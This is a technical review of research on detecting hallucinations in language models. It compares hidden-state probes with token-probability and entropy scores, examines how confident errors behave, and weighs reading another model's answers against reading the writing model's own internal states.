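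However, output scores also improve when they use only the exact answer tokens. For Mistral on HotpotQA, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reports an AUC of 0.77 for an untrained score based on the logits of those tokens. That is higher than the 0.73 from LOS-Net, a detector trained on whole responses with 10,000 labels.

Finding the answer tokens usually takes an extra step, often with another language model. Detectors of fabricated spans don't need this step, because the evaluation supplies the boundaries of each name or date. On LongFact, those boundaries help entropy as much as they help the probe, so a trained output detector might gain less there than LOS-Net gained over whole-response averages. It could still learn a lot, such as which kinds of uncertainty are harmless in a long answer.

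### PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets in *PARALLAX*, and their results for Llama-3.3-70B fill all four cells of the two-by-two table. Their trained output detector is a logistic classifier on the mean, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of a response's log-probabilities. The trained probes include SAPLMA and their own DRIFT, which uses the differences between hidden states at four layers and is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector of the same name.

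| Detector | Input | Labels | HaluBench | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Output | No | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability statistics | Output | Yes | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| INSIDE | Hidden states | No | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | Hidden states | No | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Yes | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Inter-layer probe | Hidden states | Yes | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

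Training a detector and giving it access to hidden states each help on HaluBench, which covers questions from several domains, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On HaluBench, replacing the mean log-probability with a detector trained on output-probability statistics adds 0.20, and replacing that detector with a hidden-state probe adds another 0.15.

Access to hidden states adds almost nothing here without labels. HalluShift and the inter-layer probe both use the change in hidden states between layers, but HalluShift reduces it to one fixed number and scores 0.31, which is below chance. Reversing the sign of that number would raise the score to 0.69, but knowing to reverse it requires labels.

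Hussain and Kantarcioglu draw a stronger conclusion, that detection has to use internal representations, because they found that hallucinated and correct responses have nearly the same average log-probability. But their own trained statistics reach 0.76 on HaluBench from the same log-probabilities. This counts against their conclusion, because it shows that the sequence of log-probabilities can be informative even when its average is not.

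### A control that compares answers with the reference

The main argument of *PARALLAX* is that many high scores come from the way researchers build the test sets. In four of the six datasets, the model doesn't write the answer. HaluEval, for instance, supplies a correct answer and a wrong one written by ChatGPT. To test whether wording alone gives the label away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that uses no model internals:

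score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many texts. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when the texts share no words. This control has an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.96 for the inter-layer probe. They conclude that probes with scores this high are picking up wording rather than detecting hallucination.

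The control is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. Read literally, the formula gives both answers to a question the same score, so it couldn't separate them. Presumably the real calculation compares the answer being tested with the reference answer. A correct answer that is the reference would then score 1 and almost any wrong answer would score less, so an AUC near 1 is unsurprising. Detectors in use don't have the reference answer. A probe could use the same shortcut only if its input included the reference, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu do say that these datasets put both answers in the prompt.

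Their second test provides better evidence. When Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, the inter-layer probe's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Llama's own errors mostly lacked the features that made supplied errors easy to spot.

The artefact can inflate the scores of trained output detectors too. On the supplied HaluEval answers, the mean log-probability scores 0.49, while the detector trained on output statistics scores 0.87. A trained detector learns whatever separates the two sets of answers, whether it reads hidden states or probabilities. But SAPLMA scores only 0.54 on the same data. It reads only the last token, while the inter-layer probe averages over the whole response, so the artefact may be something like length or style that builds up over many tokens.

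A fairer control would be a classifier trained only on each answer's text, without the reference, like the text block in Li, Ma and Wang's baseline. If a probe scored higher than this control, the difference would be harder to attribute to wording.

The problem also matters for *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026), which reports AUCs of up to 0.986 for a detector that combines hidden-state statistics from many layers with next-token probabilities. The test sets were HaluEval and a version of TriviaQA in which every correct answer comes from the original dataset and every wrong one from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A detector could do very well on the TriviaQA set by distinguishing Gemma's writing from the dataset's answers. Such figures are poor evidence of how well a detector finds errors in text that a model writes itself.

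### Inconsistencies in PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* has enough internal contradictions that its exact figures need care.

The text control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results but about 0.50 in a figure that presents HaluBench as free of the artefact. The higher value is probably correct, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu use it to calculate that the inter-layer probe beats the control by 0.144. The trained log-probability statistics score 0.76, slightly below the control's 0.77, which makes them suspect under the paper's rule of flagging any detector within 0.05 of the control.

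The paper describes HaluBench as freely generated text, but some of its results suggest that the answers were supplied. One of its detectors requires supplied pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, yet it scores 0.97 on HaluBench. The control also needs a reference answer for each item. The dataset has 250 correct and 250 hallucinated items, an even split that would be a coincidence if a model had simply answered 500 questions. If the answers were supplied, Llama's log-probabilities measure how unlikely someone else's text is under Llama, and the probes' score of 0.91 may partly reflect wording.

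Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists 0.78 for a classifier that measures how hidden states vary across ten sampled responses, and 0.39 for another probe. If the 0.78 is correct, hidden states do contain a useful signal on RAGTruth.

The inter-layer probe's score also varies within the paper. On HaluBench it is 0.915 in the main results and 0.804 in the table on transfer between datasets. On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, it appears as 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40 in different places. The place of the log-probability statistics detector in the two-by-two table is slightly uncertain, because the appendix lists it as needing no labels, while the methods section describes a trained logistic classifier.

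The near-chance scores on RAGTruth are weak evidence even if they are correct. The dataset has 500 responses, and a fifth are used for testing, which leaves only about 31 test items in the smaller class. With a sample that small, a detector with no skill would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so the test could easily miss a modest signal. Most of these detectors also give one score to a whole response, and averaging over hundreds of tokens would hide the first-token signal that Snel and Oh found. But the word-level probes in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* were also weak, which suggests that averaging isn't the only problem.

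### How much of the lead comes from training

The ordering on HaluBench and TruthfulQA is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the gaps are large and other studies found similar ones. Together with LOS-Net, it allows a rough estimate of how much of a probe's lead a trained output detector can match:

| Test | Untrained output score | Trained output detector | Probe | Share of the lead matched |
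|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and Movies, two models | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 83% |
| HaluBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 57% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 46% |

The rows differ partly because the detectors differ in quality. LOS-Net used full distributions and was compared with a poorly placed probe, which raises its share. The log-probability statistics have a lower share partly because they reduce each response to a few numbers and were compared with probes that had thousands of inputs. LOS-Net might have done better than these statistics on HaluBench, and a probe on the exact answer would have done better than the one used on HotpotQA. Training plausibly accounts for about half of the probes' usual lead over an untrained score, and possibly a good deal more.

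Li, Ma and Wang's results for Qwen vary just as widely. Trained output scores and hidden states perform almost equally well on multiple-choice questions, but hidden states perform clearly better on identifiers.

Access to hidden states may also reduce the number of labels a detector needs. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA and the inter-layer probe came close to their best scores with 250 labelled examples, while LOS-Net was trained on 10,000. This would help where labels are expensive, as they are for long answers. But neither paper measures how well a trained output detector performs with 250 labels, so the saving is plausible but unproven.

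### Whether the advantage survives new data

Entropy's one clear strength is that it can't overfit. A trained detector may learn patterns in its training set that don't hold on other data, and then it loses its lead over entropy, however large that lead was.

When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied LOS-Net to a new dataset or a new model without further training, it did better than chance but didn't beat the simple probability scores. Since LOS-Net can approximate those scores, it must have learned something more specific to its training data. Less than a minute of further training on labelled answers from the new setting fixed most of this problem, though a user would need such labels for every new setting. After this training, LOS-Net beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 transfers to a new dataset and 15 of 18 transfers to a new model.

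Orgad and colleagues ran the corresponding test on probes, training each on one dataset and testing it on others. The datasets included trivia, mathematics, sentiment and common-sense reasoning. Many of the AUCs were well above 0.5, but little of the advantage remained after subtracting the AUC that an untrained logit score reached on the same test data. For a new kind of task with no labels, the logits would usually have worked about as well as a probe trained on another task. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models encode truthfulness in several different ways rather than one universal way.

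*PARALLAX* shows a similar pattern, though its transfer figures may be weak evidence. Of the five inter-layer probes trained on other datasets, only the one trained on HaluEval did well on HaluBench, scoring 0.725. The other four scored between 0.31 and 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the plain mean log-probability.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Obeso and colleagues, whose 70B probe did as well on HealthBench's medical questions as on LongFact. Orgad and colleagues changed the task, so a probe trained on trivia might have to find errors in arithmetic. HealthBench mostly changes the style of the prompts, and the probe still has to find false names and dates in a long factual answer.

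Obeso and colleagues' other results fit this explanation fairly well. The probes they trained only on short answers transferred poorly to long ones, much as Orgad and colleagues would predict. The MATH results are harder to explain this way, because the main probes were trained only on factual answers. On MATH, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy for the 8B model, but it scored 0.07 higher for the 70B model, which is more than Orgad and colleagues' results would suggest. A larger model or a broader training set may produce a more general probe, but one comparison isn't enough to establish this.

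For fabricated names and dates, the trained probe's advantage over entropy therefore probably holds when the topic changes, but not always when the format does. It is still unclear whether that advantage depends on access to hidden states, because Obeso and colleagues trained no output detector on their labels. A simple test would be to keep their labelled answers and span-max training, replace each hidden state with the top 20 log-probabilities and the identities of those tokens, and evaluate the resulting detector on HealthBench. Most of the probe's advantage would come from the labels if this detector scored close to the probe, and from the hidden states if it scored close to entropy.

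## When the model is confident and wrong

Probes should be most useful on errors like the "1912" in the Curie example, which the model gave a probability of 0.95. Token probability and entropy give no warning of such errors, so any warning from the hidden states is a gain. Models make confident errors in fairly ordinary conditions, and probes catch more of them than certainty scores do. But the main comparison favours probes by design, and in a fairer test the probes were weak too.

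### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it with confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) wanted to exclude such cases and look for confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly.

They took questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and asked the model each one six times. One answer used the most probable token at every step, and the other five came from random sampling. They kept a question only if all six answers matched the reference. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions passed. The model got some but not all of the six answers right on fewer than 6% of questions.

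Next, they put harmless text before the same question and asked it again. One version sounds like a child who wants help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model answers wrongly at this stage, it has missed a question that it had just answered correctly six times.

*HACK* also tests plainer prompts, including instructions to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The new wording led to errors on 4% to 14% of the questions the models had previously answered correctly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

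Six matching answers don't prove that a model "knows" something, so the researchers tested their split by steering the model. They computed the average difference between hidden states at correct answers and at errors, then added this difference to the model's internal vectors as it answered. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that had passed the six-answer test, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model never got right. The split therefore seems to capture a real difference, although steering left most errors of both types uncorrected.

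### Where the certainty threshold falls

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy over sampled answers. For each measure they then chose the threshold that best separates errors from correct answers:

T* = the value of t that minimises (errors with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

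The data contained equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Without this balancing, errors would be rare, so the best threshold would be lower and would count more errors as confident.

By this standard, 9% to 43% of the errors in *HACK* were confident. For Mistral-7B, 18% of the TriviaQA errors and 40% of the Natural Questions errors were confident when measured by first-token probability. The shares were 11% and 20% when measured by semantic entropy.

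A detector that flags answers with certainty scores below T* would miss the errors above it, so the share of confident errors is the detector's miss rate. If 9% to 43% of the errors are confident, the detector catches the other 57% to 91%.

An answer can count as "confident" at a fairly low probability. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the threshold for Mistral-7B with the child's prompt was 0.5, and about 20% of its errors were at or above it. When a token has a probability of 0.5, all the other tokens together are equally likely, so this is much weaker confidence than the 0.95 in the Curie example. The result for Mistral-Instruct is more worrying, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, seems to increase the probability that models assign to their wrong answers, and most people use the tuned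 versions. A larger model didn't help, as the errors of Gemma-2-27B were about as confident as those of the 9B version.

Two of the three measures use only the first token, which may exaggerate the problem. Simhi and colleagues noticed that confident errors tended to begin with shorter tokens but couldn't explain why. This may be because a short token can begin several answers. For example, a model might give "New" a high probability, then split the probability of the next token between "Zealand" and "Guinea". This would fit the lower figures for semantic entropy on Mistral-7B, since that score is computed from whole answers. But Mistral-Instruct shows no such difference, so this is at best part of the explanation.

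The researchers also argue that confident errors are a distinct group, not just the tail of a noisy score, because the same questions tend to produce them under different prompts. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the confident errors under the child's prompt and the Alice and Bob prompt overlapped by 35%, compared with 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. However, the least confident errors overlapped by 29%. If a question's certainty stays similar from prompt to prompt, any group picked by certainty will overlap more than a random one, and this may explain most of the 35%.

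### Declining to answer

A system can make fewer errors by abstaining when a detector raises a warning. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested this with several certainty scores, and each missed a substantial share of the errors. The score based on how many different answers appear among repeated samples performed worst.

*HACK* adds probes to the comparison and reports the share of confident errors that each method prevents. The standard probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token in layer 15. Certainty-based abstention did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. The probe did almost equally well on both. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst.

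The researchers then trained a second probe on data in which they had raised the share of confident errors to 65%. It prevented more confident errors than any other method, but the improvement was only 1% to 5%. They call the gain slight and treat the problem as unsolved.

Only the probes were trained on labelled errors, as in most comparisons with entropy. A classifier trained on the same errors but using only the model's outputs might have held up too, but the experiment didn't include one.

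### Errors picked by the score under test

The claim that probes work where certainty fails has a more basic problem. The errors in the test were chosen because certainty scores rated them as certain, so a certainty score should be expected to do badly on them. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in their first paper that such methods should struggle here. The abstention rules in *HACK* use slightly different formulas from the ones that picked the errors, so failure wasn't guaranteed, but all of these scores measure how concentrated the same model's predictions are.

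An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Two detectors each catch 70 of 100 errors, and their misses are independent:

| | Probe flags | Probe misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| High probability | 21 | 9 | 30 |

The probe and token probability detect errors equally well overall, but testing them only on the errors that one misses makes the other look far better. The probe catches 21 of the 30 high-probability errors, all of which probability misses. Probability likewise catches 21 of the 30 errors that the probe misses.

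The probe's result on confident errors is still useful, because probability alone would miss the 21 errors it catches in the bottom row. The probe's steady performance in *HACK* is therefore decent evidence that hidden states don't just duplicate the certainty scores, but poor evidence that probes are better detectors.

A fair comparison would also count how many of the errors that the probe rates as probably correct have low token probability. It would include confident correct answers, because a probe that flagged every answer would catch every confident error. *HACK* reports how the methods treat correct answers in general, but not confident ones specifically.

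Another limitation, the first that Simhi and colleagues list, is that they used prompts to provoke the errors. The answers are also at most ten tokens long, and in each case the model had a right answer available but failed to give it. An invented court case in a long answer is often different, because there may be no real case for the model to recall.

### Errors that follow a strong association

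A fairer test sorts errors by cause instead of certainty. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete factual sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

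A large change means that the answer depended on the name. For example, the model may write "Chicago" because the city is strongly associated with Obama, although he was born in Honolulu. A small change suggests that the model had little information about the person and named a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call an error associated if its change is above the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it is below. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

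For each type, they trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. The AUCs were:

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe, final token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
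| Probe, attention weights | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

The final-token probe's AUC is higher than probability's by 0.20 and 0.17 on associated errors, but by only 0.07 and 0.03 on the others. This supports the idea that hidden states add most where probability is least informative. Even so, the probe isn't much use on associated errors. If its scores for correct answers and for errors follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.69 means it catches about 28% of associated errors while wrongly flagging 10% of correct answers. With an AUC of 0.93, it would catch about 79% at the same false-alarm rate.

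Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the table well, since the probes do best when the model recalls little. But 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the hidden states also carry some other signal.

That signal may not require hidden states. The final-token probe reads the last layer, so a classifier trained on the full logits could plausibly recover much of the probe's 0.20 lead.

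Cheang and colleagues' method of sorting errors may have made the test hard for both detectors, though it doesn't obviously favour either. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject about as much as correct answers do, and they measured that dependence inside the model, so some overlap between the hidden states of these errors and those of correct answers is unsurprising. The next-token distributions are also similar, with low entropy for both.

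A separate experiment suggests that the probes' simplicity isn't the whole problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong and answer the rest. After training on 1,000 errors of one type, it refused 82% of new errors of that type if they were unassociated, but only 33% if they were associated. This large gap remained even though fine-tuning, unlike an ordinary probe, can change the hidden states.

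Associated errors are also more common on well-known subjects. For the people and things with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% unassociated errors. For those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. Someone who trusts a probe most on famous subjects would be relying on it where it is most likely to miss errors.

### Errors that rephrasing does not fix

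Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's errors by asking the same question again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produces the right answer, the error is recoverable, and they call it a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never states any doubt, the error is persistent, and they call it a confabulation. If none does but the model says at some point that it is unsure, the error belongs to a separate group.

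All the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues collected would count as recoverable in this study, since the model had answered correctly under another prompt. They would be unusual, though, because Llama 3.1 8B answered a typical recoverable question correctly on only 13% of its paraphrases, and Gemma 3 12B on 17%. Many invented citations are probably persistent errors, because rewording can't help a model recall a paper that doesn't exist.

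Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods on the two models, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states flagged persistent errors most often, and flagged them more often than recoverable ones. Methods based on the model's stated confidence did worst on persistent errors. If this holds up, probes are better suited to plain fabrications than to the slips that Simhi and colleagues studied.

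However, the groups are so small that replacing a single method could change the ranking. Four methods are in the internal group, three compare sampled answers, and two use stated confidence. UQ Heads is in both the internal and stated-confidence groups, and IRIS is in both the internal and sampling groups.

The study's detection rates also measure only the share of errors that a method flags, not the share of correct answers it flags by mistake, so a method with a low threshold will look good. The contrast between persistent and recoverable errors within the internal group is more reliable, because each method applied the same threshold to both.

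The biggest limitation here is the definition of "confident". Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if it states no doubt, whatever the probabilities of its tokens. A plainly stated name with a probability of 0.3 counts as confident, even though token probability would flag it. The "verbal" signals that did so badly also differ from token entropy. So the results provide little evidence about whether hidden states catch errors that token probabilities miss.

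A user with only text access can try adding an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know". With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were persistent errors and 2% came with stated doubt. With the invitation added, the shares were 4% and 32%, so the model could express doubt about most of its persistent errors. These figures slightly overstate how readily it did so, because one doubtful reply among all the rewordings of a question was enough to move that question out of the persistent group.

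The methods that use uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the few persistent errors that remained, compared with 36% of the recoverable errors. But the results varied so much from method to method that this difference is only suggestive.

### Wrong answers that a probe rates as correct

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They started with a probe and examined which errors it did not detect as Qwen3 models worked through hard mathematics problems.

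Researchers took solutions that ended in a wrong answer and restarted the model from many points in each one. In some solutions, the near misses, the model could still reach the right answer from every point they tried. In others it could do so only up to a certain step, after which almost every continuation failed. In a third group it almost never succeeded, even from the beginning.

The main probe was trained to predict whether the final answer was correct. For the 8B model, it gave at least a 0.5 probability of being correct to 47% of the near misses and 81% of the solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable. The figure for problems that the model could hardly ever solve was within two percentage points of 81%. The probe therefore most often rated wrong solutions as likely to be correct when the model was unlikely to correct itself.

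This seems to conflict with the finding that internal signals do better on persistent errors, but the tasks and training are very different. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, this time to predict how often the restarted solutions succeeded, and it ranked the failures in the opposite order. In a random pair with one near miss and one solution spoiled by a single step, the first probe rated the spoiled solution more likely to be correct 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The blind spot therefore depends on how researchers train the probe as well as on what the hidden states contain. The two probes differed in several ways, so the labels alone may not have caused the reversal.

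The 81% also needs careful interpretation because most of the solutions used to calibrate the probe were correct. Even a well-calibrated probe will therefore often give a wrong answer a probability above 0.5. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

The results also don't show that output-side information would catch the failures the probe misses. Across all solutions, the probe had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the 8B model's text, such as how often it backtracks. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure which types of failure the text classifier misses, and it may well miss the same ones as the probe.

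They also tested whether a probe could find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable. For the 4B model, a probe trained specifically for this failed in all ten runs to beat a simple rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length alone. Faulty data may be partly to blame, since for about half of the solutions the hidden state that should have represented the last step came from an earlier one. Finding a wrong name is probably easier than finding the step where an argument goes wrong, because it is clear which tokens to check.

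### Confident fabrications in long answers

The factual tests above all use short answers, but the figures from Obeso and colleagues for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact allow a rough estimate for long ones. When each method wrongly flagged 10% of correct entities, entropy found about 6 of every 20 fabrications and the linear probe found 13. The probe therefore found at least 7 of the 14 that entropy missed, since at most 6 of its 13 were ones that entropy also found.

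This estimate avoids the selection problem because both recall figures cover all the entities, not just those where entropy fails. But the 14 missed fabrications aren't necessarily confident errors. Many correct names have high entropy, which pushes the threshold up, so the model can be fairly uncertain about a fabricated name and the name will still fall below the threshold. The probe may have found all 7 among names like these and none among tokens the model gave a probability of 0.95.

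The labelled answers from Obeso and colleagues could show whether the probe detects confident errors. A researcher could take every name, date and citation whose tokens all had a probability above 0.9, whether true or false, and compute the probe's AUC on that set. They could run a detector trained on output probabilities on the same set to test whether the probe's advantage depends on access to hidden states. They could then repeat the comparison on the items that the probe scores as least likely to be false.

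An invented name usually starts with a guess, so the maximum entropy over the span will often catch it at the first token. Every token of a wrong answer will be highly probable only if something pulls the model firmly towards that answer, such as a strong association between the subject and a particular year or city. These errors look like the associated errors in the short-answer results, on which the final-token probes scored 0.63 and 0.69. If long answers behave the same way, many of the fabrications that a probe catches and entropy misses will be moderately uncertain ones, and both methods will often miss the most confident ones.

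## Whether the writing model's own states are needed, and what access is worth

Most of the probes so far read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. A probe can instead read the hidden states of a second model, the reader, as it processes that answer. The writer affects the reader's hidden states only through the text, so the method treats the writer as a black box, and anyone with the answer and an open-weight model can build such a probe. If probes on readers work as well as probes on the writer, the advantage of probes over entropy gives outsiders little reason to ask for access to the writer's internals.

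### Probes on another model's answers

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models, using that model's own labelled answers, and tested every probe on the answers of all five. AUCs on another model's answers were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. The 70B model's own LoRA probe finds about 14 of 20 fabrications when it wrongly flags 10% of correct entities. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, losing 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC would reduce the 14 to 12 or 13.

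Probes on larger reader models did better whichever model had written the text, though larger models also get more LoRA weights under the same settings, which may explain part of this. Every probe also did better on the answers of smaller models than on those of larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suspect that larger models state true facts that a smaller reader doesn't know, so the reader can't tell them from made-up ones. This is a problem for outsiders, because the strongest models are closed and the open model used to read their text will usually be weaker.

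The probes may transfer so well because they partly learned to flag obscure facts that Claude couldn't confirm. Obscurity is visible in the text, so the writer's own hidden states would have no advantage on that part of the test. The gap could also differ for linear probes, which can't reshape the reader's hidden states as LoRA probes do.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, also found that the model that wrote an answer had little advantage in judging it. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether answers to MMLU questions were correct. Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly. They then hid the answers and had each model predict whether Llama would get a question right. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's 78.2%. This similarity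 is weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

Their results for a smaller reader are more useful. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on labelled answers from eight models, and it reached an AUC of 0.890 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.865 on Gemma3-27B's. Versions trained only on the tested model's answers reached 0.857 and 0.811. So an 8B reader can judge a 27B writer fairly well, and training it on other models' answers as well as the writer's improves its accuracy. It transferred less well to new datasets.

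### Small readers and closed models

Han and colleagues also tried their claim probes on answers that other models had written. The AUCs for Llama readers of different sizes were:

| Reader | Answers by Llama 405B | Answers by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Llama 70B | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Llama 405B | 0.76 | 0.71 |

On the 405B model's answers, the 8B and 70B readers did about as well as the 405B model itself. But the 405B model was also reading reworded claims, so the comparison doesn't test the hidden states it computed while writing, which are the ones an outsider would request.

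Every reader did worse on GPT-4o-mini's answers. That model's hidden states are not available, so we can't tell whether they would have worked better or whether its errors are harder to detect. Either way, 0.62 to 0.71 is a poor result for a customer who wants to check a closed model.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found some advantage to reading a text with the model that wrote it, but the size of the reading model mattered more. Their method learns a few extra input vectors, inserts them into the text, and trains them together with a linear probe. On TriviaQA this raised the AUC for Qwen3-8B from 0.762 with an ordinary linear probe to 0.856. They then tested detectors built on three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B on one another's answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but for a given model's answers, the best detector was usually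 the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Each detector was also trained only on its own model's answers, so its advantage on them may come from familiarity with similar text rather than from reading the writing model's own hidden states.

### Errors that two models don't share

The main argument for building a detector around the writer is that different models make different errors. Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models could both answer, changed the prompt, and compared the questions that each model then got wrong. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity:

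J = (questions both models got wrong) / (questions at least one got wrong)

It was only 0.09 to 0.16. The paper describes the denominator as every question that both models know, but 0.16 would then be impossible, since no model got more than 14% of its known questions wrong.

If the two models make equally many errors, these values mean that they share 17% to 28% of them. That is more than chance would produce, since two models that each got a random 10% of the questions wrong would have a similarity of about 0.05. A single model's errors also vary with the prompt, and had a similarity of only 0.29 to 0.47 between two prompts.

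Low overlap could help a reader that sees the finished answer. Suppose the writer dates Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1912, but the reader has learned that it was 1911. The reader's hidden state at "12" may then reflect a mismatch that the writer's does not. Readers might therefore help detect confident errors, which are often hard to detect from the writer's own hidden states, but none of these studies tests readers on such errors separately.

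Predicting failure is harder for a reader that sees only the question, because it has to predict whether another model will fail. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on each model's hidden states at the last token of the question to predict its own success and that of the other two. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states predicted its success no better than another model's did in mathematics, and the same was true of two of the three models on factual questions.

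This is partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe can do well by estimating how hard a question is for the reader. Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on the writer's own hidden states did about 5% better, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage grew with depth, which would fit a model retrieving facts from its own memory. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

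This is decent evidence that the writer's hidden states contain something a reader's lack, but it exaggerates how much a user would gain. In this subset, the writer is wrong whenever the reader is right, so a probe that has learned to expect the writer to answer correctly whenever the reader can will be misled every time. The advantage mostly disappears on the full test sets, which better reflect ordinary use.

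### Training on the writer's own errors

Simhi and colleagues also note that a probe trained on a model's own errors detects them better than one trained on a generic dataset. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) compares a probe trained on errors the model made on questions it could answer with one trained on correct answers and plausible wrong ones that Mistral wrote. The first did better on all three models.

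Both probes use hidden states from the same model, so the experiment supports training on the writing model's real errors but doesn't compare its hidden states with those of another model reading the same text. A probe on the reading model could be trained on those errors too, since they are just text.

The main problem with generic data may be that its answers are invented. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Llama-3.1-8B's long answers, and its AUCs were within 0.02 of those it reached when trained on Mistral's own. Real errors from another model seem nearly as useful as the writing model's own, at least for fabricated names and dates. If so, labelled answers can be reused for new models, which reduces labelling costs.

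### Errors against a supplied document

The results so far mostly concern facts that a model recalls from memory. When a model works from a supplied document, another model can read the same document, so what the writing model remembers matters much less. The writing model's hidden states should therefore add less in this setting.

*Grounding Probes* tests readers on this task using RAGTruth. The reader processes the document, question and answer in one pass, and a linear probe scores the reader's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. AUCs ranged from 0.879 with a 3B reader to 0.894 with a 14B one. With the 14B reader, a single probe's AUC ranged from 0.81 on GPT-4's answers to 0.92 on Llama-2-13B's, and removing a writer from the training data lowered the AUC by at most about 0.02.

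The reader's hidden states also improved the results of a good text classifier. LettuceDetect, a smaller model fine-tuned to mark unsupported passages, had an AUC of 0.864 on the same answers, and averaging its score with the probe's raised this to 0.924. Asking the readers whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73, but this used a single untuned prompt, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

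*Grounding Probes* doesn't test the writing model's own hidden states. Other researchers have found those states close to useless on RAGTruth, but they scored individual words. In *Grounding Probes*, reading a single token also did much worse than averaging over tokens, so the difference in results may come more from how the states were read than from which model they came from.

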